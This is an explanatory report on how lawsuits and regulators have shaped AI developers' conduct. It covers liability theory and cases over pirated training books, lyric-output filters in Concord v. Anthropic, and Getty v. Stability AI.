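# Private Lawsuits and Regulators: What Each Has Changed in How AI Developers Behave

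## How lawsuits and regulators put pressure on a developer

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, that train large AI models and offer them to the public. In the United States and Europe, they face three main kinds of legal pressure. People, companies or groups that say a developer harmed them can bring a private lawsuit. A public official, such as a US state attorney general, can bring a public enforcement suit, which a court also decides. A regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, is a public body that can set rules, demand information or order a company to act without first winning a trial. Developers have changed how they gather training data, filter what their models produce, protect young users and report safety tests, often while facing more than one of these pressures, so working out which pressure caused which change requires some knowledge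 of how each works.

### Private lawsuits

Most claims for injury fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Its default standard is negligence, or liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that AI developers already have a duty to take such care, because everyone owes it to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it was careful. Courts apply that standard mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability, which covers defective goods, mixes the two standards, and in 2024 there was little case law on whether software counts as a product. Copyright owners have a separate claim under statute. In the United States, they can often seek statutory damages,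 an amount per work within limits set by law, without having to prove what the copying cost them.

A case starts when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service, the defendant generally has 21 days to answer. Before answering, it can file a motion to dismiss, arguing for example that the law recognises no such claim, or that the plaintiff has no real connection to the harm. Winning this motion saves a developer money because it usually avoids most of discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. Discovery can reveal internal emails and test results, although at first only the other side sees them. Evidence from discovery does not automatically enter the trial record.

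Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts. If the case reaches a jury, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Few cases get that far, and most end with a judge's ruling or a settlement.

A plaintiff who wins may receive money (damages) or a court order to do something or stop doing it (an injunction). Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss, and punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. A settlement is a contract that binds only the people who sign it. They may keep its terms secret, so a lawsuit can change a company's conduct without outsiders being able to read what the company agreed to. Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, are an exception because a judge has to approve the settlement.

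Lawsuits are slow: Van der Merwe and colleagues report that many take several years to go from filing to final judgment, and some take decades. They add that the prospect of a long and expensive case can make a company more careful. But a developer that fears a negligence claim may also avoid investigating or writing down the dangers of its own model, since the records could later help a plaintiff.

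### Suits by public officials

A public enforcement suit usually begins with an investigation that the public never hears about. For example, consumer-protection staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, can send a company a civil investigative demand (FTC, 2025). Like a subpoena, the demand can require documents or testimony, but it can also require written answers to questions. The company can petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. State attorneys general have comparable tools under their own states' laws.

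Once the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to, it can ask a federal court for an injunction. The case then goes through much the same stages as a private one. But a public official need not have suffered any injury, and starts the case with documents that a private plaintiff would still be trying to obtain. The claims also differ. Consumer-protection law forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and a state can also allege a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. A court can order the defendant to stop the nuisance. These cases often settle through a court order, whose terms are usually public, and a company that breaks those terms has to go back before the judge.

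### Regulators

The FTC can also act as a regulator, without going to court first. It issues its own complaint, and the company can either contest the charges before an administrative law judge or sign a consent agreement without admitting liability. If the company signs, the agency normally takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. Each later violation of the order carries a civil penalty, though a federal court has to impose it. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports about their business even when it does not suspect a particular violation, which lets it study a whole industry.

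An order of this kind binds one company, whereas a rule binds every company in a category in advance. A regulator usually publishes a draft, consults on it, issues a final rule, supervises companies for a period and fines those that do not comply. The FTC must have reason to believe that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent before it can start on a rule against it, and must offer hearings at which interested parties can do some cross-examination.

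In the EU the legislature wrote the main duties into a statute, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from 2 August 2025, but as artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, points out, the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers began only a year later. During that year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could engage with companies only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

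The European Commission can now compel developers to act, starting with a request for documents and information. It can also evaluate a model, under procedures set out in a 2026 Commission regulation. For this, the EU AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can also require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €300 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. The office could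 send them without anyone first showing an injury, but more than five years had passed since the Act was proposed.

### When liability works better and when regulation does

The standard account of how to choose between tort liability and safety regulation is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). Shavell named four factors that determine which controls a risk better.

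The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risks and the cost of reducing them. If the company knows more than any official, it makes sense to leave the decision with the company and make it pay for the harm it causes. If the agency knows more, a rule is better. In *Restraining ChatGPT* (December 2023), the legal scholar Roee Sarel judged that AI developers probably know more, because the technology moves quickly and they know which precautions would fit their own code. Staffing also suggests that developers know more. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Still, an agency that can see inside several companies may learn things that no single developer knows.

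The pressure from a lawsuit also depends on how much the company can pay. A company that cannot cover the full damages is "judgment-proof". It has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what its assets can cover, and that uncovered share grows with the size of the disaster.

The people harmed may also never sue. Shavell gave several reasons: the harm may be spread across so many people that none of them has enough at stake, it may appear only years later, or the victims may be unable to tell who caused it. In an AI example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

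The last factor is what each system costs to run. Courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check conduct whether or not anything goes wrong. Shavell (2012) argued that this saves money under negligence law and so lets courts examine each case in more detail. But the cases that do arise are expensive. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, Shavell (2008) cited estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive.

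Sarel applied the four factors to ChatGPT and found that three tended to favour liability, though ability to pay did so only if the developer had enough money. The fourth, the chance of escaping suit, favoured regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Their different examples explain much of the disagreement. Sarel's main example was a lawyer whose client loses out because a chatbot supplied false information, a modest loss to one identifiable person. Van der Merwe and colleagues had in mind cases like a computer worm that escapes from a test and spreads to millions of machines.

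For example, suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $300,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut expected harm from $1 million to $500,000. That reduction is larger than the precaution's cost, so the developer ought to buy it.

Under strict liability, if only 40% of such harms lead to a successful suit, the developer can expect to pay $400,000 without the precaution and $200,000 with it. The precaution costs $300,000 and saves only $200,000, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that has taken the precaution owes nothing, so taking it saves $400,000 and is worth the cost. But if the court makes a careless developer pay only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, the saving drops back to $200,000.

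Shavell would make up for missing suits by raising the damages in those that succeed. With a 40% chance of liability, the court would multiply the award by 1/0.4, or 2.5, and a $250 million award would restore the full $500,000 incentive. But a developer with only $100 million in assets could not pay that award, so its incentive would not increase.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines these effects in one formula. The social goal is to minimise *x + p(x)h*, where *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance of a suit and *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, *y*. In the example above, the developer buys the precaution only if *q · min(h, y)* is more than $60 million. An 80% chance of a suit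 would be enough if the developer's assets covered the harm, and assets of $70 million would be enough if a suit were certain. With an 80% chance of a suit and assets of $70 million, the figure is only $56 million, so the developer skips the precaution.

If a regulator required the precaution, it would no longer matter that some lawsuits are never filed or that some developers have too few assets to pay damages. But a regulator can misjudge costs and risks. If it overestimates the cost of the precaution at $600,000, it will not require it, and society forgoes a net gain of $200,000 for each developer. If it estimates the risk at 1% when it is really 0.2%, it will require every developer to spend $300,000 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Gaps in liability push developers towards too little care, while a mistaken rule can require too little or too much, and it repeats the error at every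 company it covers.

Even a rule that is right on average fits most companies badly. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm that different parties might cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The best single standard has everyone spend $86.12 on care. That is too much for parties who would cause less than $55,000 of harm and too little for the rest. Whether liability does better depends on how far missing suits and limited assets weaken it:

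| Assets | Chance of suit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining regulation with lawsuits works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a lower minimum because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. In the last case, the threat is too weak to add anything.

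Sarel criticized combining lawsuits with regulation, warning that a regulator may relax if it expects lawsuits to deter harm, and that companies will do the bare minimum if compliance protects them from suit. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer see more merit in such protection. They argue that fear of litigation can hold back useful activity when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, and that in some situations compliance with a safety standard should rule out tort liability altogether. US courts by default treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find that evidence insufficient.

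### Tracing a change to its cause

Theory predicts how a company should respond to each kind of pressure, but the evidence on whether a particular company did respond is usually unclear. For example, a developer might add parental controls because a family sued, because an agency opened an inquiry, because newspapers covered both, or because schools would not buy the product without them.

A change that a company completed before a complaint arrived is not a response to that complaint. It may still be a response to the threat of one, since companies read draft laws and expect lawsuits. For example, a model provider that published its documentation in spring 2026, before the EU could fine it, may well have done so because of the coming fines.

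A company's stated reasons for a change are useful but not fully reliable evidence of what caused it. A defendant has a motive to avoid linking a new safeguard to a lawsuit, because the link looks like an admission that the product needed one. An explanation that is awkward for the company deserves more weight, such as a statement to customers that it has postponed a launch because a regulator objected.

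The strongest evidence that a lawsuit or regulator changed a developer's behavior is a settlement, injunction or agency order that requires the specific change. Even this can overstate the effect, because settlements sometimes require what the company was already doing.

Comparison is the best way to check whether a lawsuit or regulator caused a change. If competitors that faced no suit made the same change in the same month, customer demand or bad press becomes a more plausible cause, though those competitors may also have feared being sued next. If a company changes its product in only one country, just after that country's regulator objected, it is hard to think of another cause. A safeguard that disappears when a case ends probably existed because of the case.

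We can compare episodes by asking what changed, how quickly it changed, and how much time and money it took to learn what the developer did, what it knew and what precautions were possible. The change may be to the product, a contract or a published policy, or it may affect only the company's finances. Its speed is measured from the first complaint, inquiry or draft law. In a private lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers bear much of the burden of gathering the information and the defendant bears the rest. Taxpayers fund an official investigation, while a reporting rule puts most of the work on the developer.

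A rule covers a whole category of companies from the start, while a settlement covers one company and spreads only if others copy it. Tort law gives them a reason to. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, so if one developer adopts a safeguard under threat of a suit and enough others follow, courts can hold the rest to that standard.

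## Pirated books and where training data comes from

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright holders of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was the largest in the history of copyright class actions. The case also produced a detailed public account of how Anthropic got its training data, so readers can check which changes in its practices came before the lawsuit and which came after.

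### How Anthropic got its books

Large language models learn to write from huge amounts of text, and Anthropic came to value books as examples of good writing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library Library Genesis, or LibGen. Anthropic took at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. A cofounder wrote "just in time!" to colleagues when that library became available, according to the court's *Order on Class Certification*.

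Anthropic could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became less keen to train on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. That spring Turvey emailed major publishers about licences, but he let the conversations lapse and turned to book distributors and retailers. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

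### From complaint to settlement

On 19 August 2024, three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books, both to build its library and to train its models. Anthropic dropped a plan to seek dismissal and asked for early summary judgment on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. A court decides whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market.

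On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic had used the books in several ways and that each use needed its own justification. He found that training was fair use and highly "transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the original books. The authors argued that the models would flood the market with competing works. Alsup assumed that they would, but compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, partly because Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup wrote that such copies would have made it a different case.

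Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and stayed inside the company.

Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic argued that the downloads were lawful because it needed them for training, which was a lawful purpose. But it had also kept books it had decided never to train on, and planned to keep everything forever. Alsup concluded that Anthropic had built a general-purpose library without paying for it, and that each pirated copy displaced demand for a legitimate one. Buying the same book later would not cancel the liability, though it might reduce the damages. Alsup set a trial over the pirated copies for December.

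The legal news service MLex reported on 17 July 2025, in *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic*, that Alsup had let the three authors represent everyone who owned the rights to books in Anthropic's copies of LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup left out Books3 because its files made titles and authors hard to identify, according to the law firm Benesch. He also refused to certify a class for the books Anthropic had bought and scanned.

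To qualify for the settlement, a book needed a standard identifying number, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) put the number of downloaded books at about seven million, but the final list had 482,460 works. Duplicates explain part of the drop. Anthropic held five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. But the registration rule also excluded many authors, including some whose publishers had never registered their books. Authors Alliance observed in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) that the most substantial objections to the settlement came from people outside it.

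Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the certification. Law360 reported that the company argued that ownership, registration, validity and damages raised separate issues for each copyright. The appeals court had not ruled when the two sides signed a term sheet on 25 August 2025, just over a year after the complaint.

### The arithmetic behind the settlement

Statutory damages per work depend mainly on the defendant's state of mind. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) gives a range from $200 if Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was fair use to $150,000 if it infringed wilfully. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000.

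| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum, and the most common award | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about 2% of the largest possible award. Suppose Anthropic expected to pay either the maximum or nothing. Settling would then be cheaper on average if it thought its chance of losing was above 2.1%. If the most it could lose was $30,000 a work, that threshold would rise to about 10%. Anthropic also faced the cost of a trial and appeals.

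Alsup's ruling on training did little to reduce this risk, because Anthropic could owe the full amount for pirating a book even if training on it was legal. The class certification mattered far more, because it made the maximum award about 80,000 times larger. The three authors alone could have won at most $900,000 for the six of their books that Anthropic had pirated. In July 2025, The Recorder, a legal newspaper, quoted a commentator who thought that Anthropic could face "business-ending liability".

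Class actions and statutory damages thus solved a problem Shavell identified, in which harm is so widely spread that no victim has enough reason to sue. They may also have overcorrected, since a pirated copy of a $20 book costs the copyright owner at most a few dollars in lost royalties and profit, yet the smallest ordinary award is $750. The high award makes more sense if most piracy never reaches court, but it gives a company a strong reason to settle even a case it might win.

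The authors also had reasons to settle. A jury might have found for Anthropic, a judge could have cut an excessive award, and appeals could have taken years.

### What Anthropic had to do

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay the $1.5 billion in four instalments over two years. Within 30 days of final judgment, Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies made from them. It must certify the deletion in writing to the class's lawyers. It can keep its scans of purchased books and anything it has another legal duty to preserve.

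In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, scanning and training, but only for works on the list. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct after 25 August 2025. The agreement is not a licence, so it gives Anthropic no right to train on these books in future.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the deal on 20 July 2026, 23 months after the complaint. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those on the list. Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources, set up a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín said the settlement could not provide these remedies.

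Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after fees and expenses. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher usually split the money equally. Two law firms appealed over fees in August 2026, and a class member filed a notice of appeal against the settlement itself on 31 August, which could delay payment. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits.

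Finding out what Anthropic had done took tens of depositions, hundreds of thousands of pages and terabytes of data. The class's lawyers paid for their side of this work in advance, with no guarantee of recovering anything. The court valued their past and expected hours at $27.1 million and multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the risk and the result. The $101.6 million fee comes out of the settlement fund.

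### Whether the lawsuit changed how Anthropic gets books

Anthropic hired Turvey six months before the complaint, so *Bartz* cannot have caused its decision to look for a legal source of books. Benesch says the scanning began in 2024, but the fair use ruling gives no date for the first purchase, so some or even most of the buying may have happened after the authors sued.

The wider threat of lawsuits is a more likely cause. Other authors had sued OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023, and according to Anthropic's own records, it had doubts about pirated books for legal reasons. That evidence deserves weight because it hurt Anthropic by suggesting that the company knew the risk and kept the files anyway.

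The duty to destroy those files is much easier to trace to the lawsuit. Anthropic had planned to keep them forever, and the settlement requires their deletion. The effect on Claude is harder to determine. Anthropic states in the agreement that it did not train any commercially released language model on any part of LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of both, so the two accounts are consistent only if those models were never released commercially. Anthropic's statement does not mention Books3, and outsiders cannot check the statement because they cannot see the training data.

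The case may even have weakened developers' incentive to license books. Alsup ruled that a developer can buy a book, scan it and train on it without further permission. If the book is second-hand, its author receives nothing from the sale. Anthropic had already chosen to do this instead of negotiating with publishers, and the ruling gave other developers a reason to do the same.

### Meta's choice between licences and pirated libraries

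Meta faced the same choice. Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which a group of authors brought in July 2023, showed that Meta had first looked into paying. According to Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 opinion, the company discussed spending up to $100 million on licences but had trouble finding out who held the necessary rights, and then turned to LibGen.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes documents that allegedly show Meta executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, approving the use of LibGen despite internal warnings about the legal risk. One employee called the library "essential" to matching the best models. Staff also believed that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were using the same kind of source. If each company thinks its rivals are training on pirated books, it would probably expect to fall behind by stopping alone. A threat of liability that covers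 all of them could ease that concern by giving its rivals a reason to stop too.

Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta on training two days after Alsup's decision, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He stressed that other plaintiffs with better evidence might win. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloads as part of the training rather than as a separate use. Two judges of the same court thus disagreed about whether a later fair use can excuse piracy. Neither ruling binds other judges, and because Anthropic settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view.

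A narrower claim against Meta is still pending. Meta downloaded books with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a user's computer can upload pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest. The authors suing Meta say it helped those other users infringe copyright. According to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the court allowed them to add this claim in March 2026 but refused their request for broader discovery on a possible class. As of 31 July, the case was still in discovery. A magistrate judge had ruled that Meta could withhold some internal communications about the legality of torrenting because they were privileged legal advice.

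The uploading claim is separate from the question the authors lost. Even if Meta needed its own copy of a book for training, it did not obviously need to give parts of that copy to strangers.

### Licensing deals and other developers

Most large developers faced the threat of similar suits. White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) counted around 47 US copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025. Wolters Kluwer observed after the *Bartz* settlement that most new suits over books alleged downloading from pirate libraries, because that claim can succeed even if training is fair use.

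Two lawyers at Jones Walker argued in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025) that publishers can now offer developers a choice between paying for a licence and risking discovery. They advised companies to document the source of all their data and to consider deleting doubtful material and retraining their models. Their advice is weak evidence of what companies have actually done.

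Some developers have bought licences, but the timing often makes it hard to credit a particular suit. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins confirmed a deal to license books to an AI company and offered authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence. The authors' suit against Anthropic was only three months old, and Alsup had not yet ruled. Developers also pay for things that a lawsuit does not affect, such as clean files, regular updates and the right to show text to users.

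A clearer example comes from music. In June 2024, Universal Music Group sued Udio, a company whose model generates songs. They settled in October 2025, and as part of the deal Universal agreed to license music for a new Udio service.

The cost of licences may fall hardest on small companies. The legal scholar Crouch (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can afford large payments that would keep a start-up out of the market. He favours a statutory or collective licence, which would let developers use many works for a standard fee. Buying and scanning used books is cheaper than licensing, but it still cost Anthropic many millions of dollars.

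Outsiders cannot tell how many developers have stopped using pirated books. A licence shows that a company has one lawful source, but not what else it trains on. The Jones Walker lawyers add that many companies cannot fully trace their own data, because they collected it from across the web or got it from someone else. Even a developer that wanted to remove every pirated book might miss copies inside larger datasets.

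### Whether lawsuits made developers more secretive

Critics argue that copyright suits discourage developers from disclosing their training data, and Meta's experience supports them. In February 2023, Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first LLaMA model. Authors who sued Meta that July cited this disclosure to show that the company had copied their books. Eleven days after they filed, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources.

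Eleven days is too short for that suit to explain the change, since Meta must have prepared most of the paper earlier. But programmers had sued over an AI coding tool in November 2022, and artists had sued the makers of image generators in January 2023, so Meta had reason to expect lawsuits over books.

OpenAI's record better supports the reply that competition caused the secrecy. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two collections of books by name and size but did not explain where they came from. In March 2023, three months before authors sued OpenAI, its technical report on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about how the company had built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety. It also withheld the model's size and the computing power used to train it, details that would have been much more useful to a rival than to a copyright plaintiff.

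Competition is a less convincing explanation for Llama 2. Meta let outsiders download the model and published its architecture and the amount of text it was trained on, but became vaguer about where the text came from. A company that mainly feared rivals would probably have hidden more. Still, a good choice of data can itself be a trade secret, so this doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits was the cause.

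A lawsuit gives a developer a reason to guard its records. Anthropic gave the authors a spreadsheet of the data it had used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. It also resisted explaining which pirated copies it had used for other purposes. Alsup held these gaps against the company.

The same lawsuit revealed how large Anthropic's pirated library was, when the company downloaded the books and why it avoided licences, none of which Anthropic had volunteered. But the case settled before a trial could reveal more, and the settlement does not require the company to publish what it trains on now. Some new laws do require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

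## Output filters and promises to pay customers' legal costs

The pirated books cases were mainly about training data, but other copyright owners have sued developers over their models' outputs, claiming that the models return lyrics, photographs or news articles. Alongside these suits, developers added or strengthened output filters, which stop a model from returning certain text, images or audio. They also began to offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to pay customers' legal costs and damages if someone sues them over the product.

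### How filters work

Models memorise some of the text they learn from, especially passages that appear often on the web. Anthropic staff wrote in an August 2023 internal memo that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). A developer can try to keep memorised text from users by training the model to refuse, or by checking users' requests or the model's answers.

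In refusal training, the model learns from examples in which it declines to give a long copyrighted passage and offers something else, such as a summary. It then tends to refuse similar requests, but an unusual request may get a different response. Training can also make a model more likely to reproduce copyrighted text. The music publishers suing Anthropic say that its human reviewers preferred answers with accurate lyrics over those with mistakes.

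In output matching, a separate program compares the model's answer with an index of known texts before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if the two overlap for more than a set length. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion, plus about 150 characters of the surrounding code, with public code on GitHub. If the set length is too short, the filter blocks common phrases and legitimate quotations, but if it is too long, the whole chorus of a song can get through. Matching also misses close paraphrases and any work missing from the index.

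Prompt blocking stops a request before the model answers it. The developer can block particular words or use a second model to judge what the user wants. This works poorly when the model gives users protected text they didn't ask for. According to the publishers, Anthropic's records show that Claude gave people lyrics when they had asked for translations, guitar chords or help with homework.

### The guardrails agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic*

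Concord, Universal and ABKCO, three music publishers, sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs. A month later they asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is going on. They wanted Anthropic to keep its filters, which both sides call guardrails, and to stop using their lyrics to train future models.

The case began in Tennessee, where the court decided it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and transferred the case to California. The two sides then settled the request about filters, and Judge Eumi Lee made their agreement a court order on 2 January 2025, more than 14 months after the complaint.

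Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails on its current models and products, and apply consistent guardrails to the input and output text of new ones. Anthropic can change how the guardrails work as long as the changes do not "materially diminish" their efficacy.

While the case is open, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing if Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic must investigate quickly and reply in detail, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it will not. The publishers can then ask the court for expedited intervention. Lee can enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means", which would presumably include ordering a repair or holding Anthropic in contempt. But the agreement sets no maximum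 error rate or fixed penalty, so a single leaked lyric would not automatically put Anthropic in breach.

Anthropic gave up little by signing, since the agreement mostly requires what it was already doing. Lyrics also matter little to its business. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said under oath that the company has "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically. Anthropic would have given up much more under the request about training, which it fought. Lee refused that request in March 2025 because money could make up for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

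The two sides disagree about whether the lawsuit produced the guardrails. The publishers say Anthropic added them only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replies that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Even by Anthropic's account, some of the improvement came later, and the lawsuit is a likely reason. The clearest effect of the case is that Anthropic now risks a return to court if it weakens its filters or leaves them off a new model.

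The filters did not stop every lyric. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (March 2026), the publishers cite outputs produced after they sued that reproduced words from "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas". They also say their investigators got exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs now in the case by asking for them directly. They argue that copies given to an investigator infringe copyright just as copies given to the public do.

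Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude for lyrics is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence. The publishers had also claimed that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025 but let an amended version proceed that October. By then, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had alleged that Anthropic earned money each time a user asked for their lyrics. Anthropic says the publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, the night before it filed its own motion. The remaining question is whether Anthropic itself does the copying when Claude answers.

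Lee heard both sides' requests for summary judgment on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. She suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

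The same publishers filed a second suit in January 2026, seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. The suit is mainly about downloads from pirate libraries but also alleges that Claude still reproduces the publishers' lyrics. In August, Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim about outputs because the complaint contained no examples. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that she dismissed claims against the company and its chief executive in early November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Better filters may have made examples harder to find, but the publishers may also have focused on the piracy claims, where damages could be larger.

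### How blocked prompts narrowed *Getty v. Stability AI*

In the UK, a filter helped end a claim before a judge ruled on it. In 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty photographs and that the model's images copied some of them.

After Getty sued, Stability blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced the infringing examples. Getty dropped its claim over outputs shortly before closing submissions in June 2025. Smith (2025) recorded in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty had by then "substantially achieved" what a court could have given it. Getty also dropped its main claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

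Stability avoided a ruling on outputs by making a narrow change. It blocked the prompts in evidence, but the judge did not mention any wider duty to stop similar images, and other photographers gained no precedent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that another copyright owner might still sue over outputs. Blocking prompts also works only on services that Stability runs. Anyone can download versions of Stable Diffusion and use them without the company's filters.

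Getty continued with two other claims. It partly won its trade mark claim, because some generated images carried versions of its watermarks. Stability had tried to blame users for the watermarks, but the court held the company responsible, according to a Getty statement quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. Getty lost the other claim, which argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge let Getty appeal on that point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

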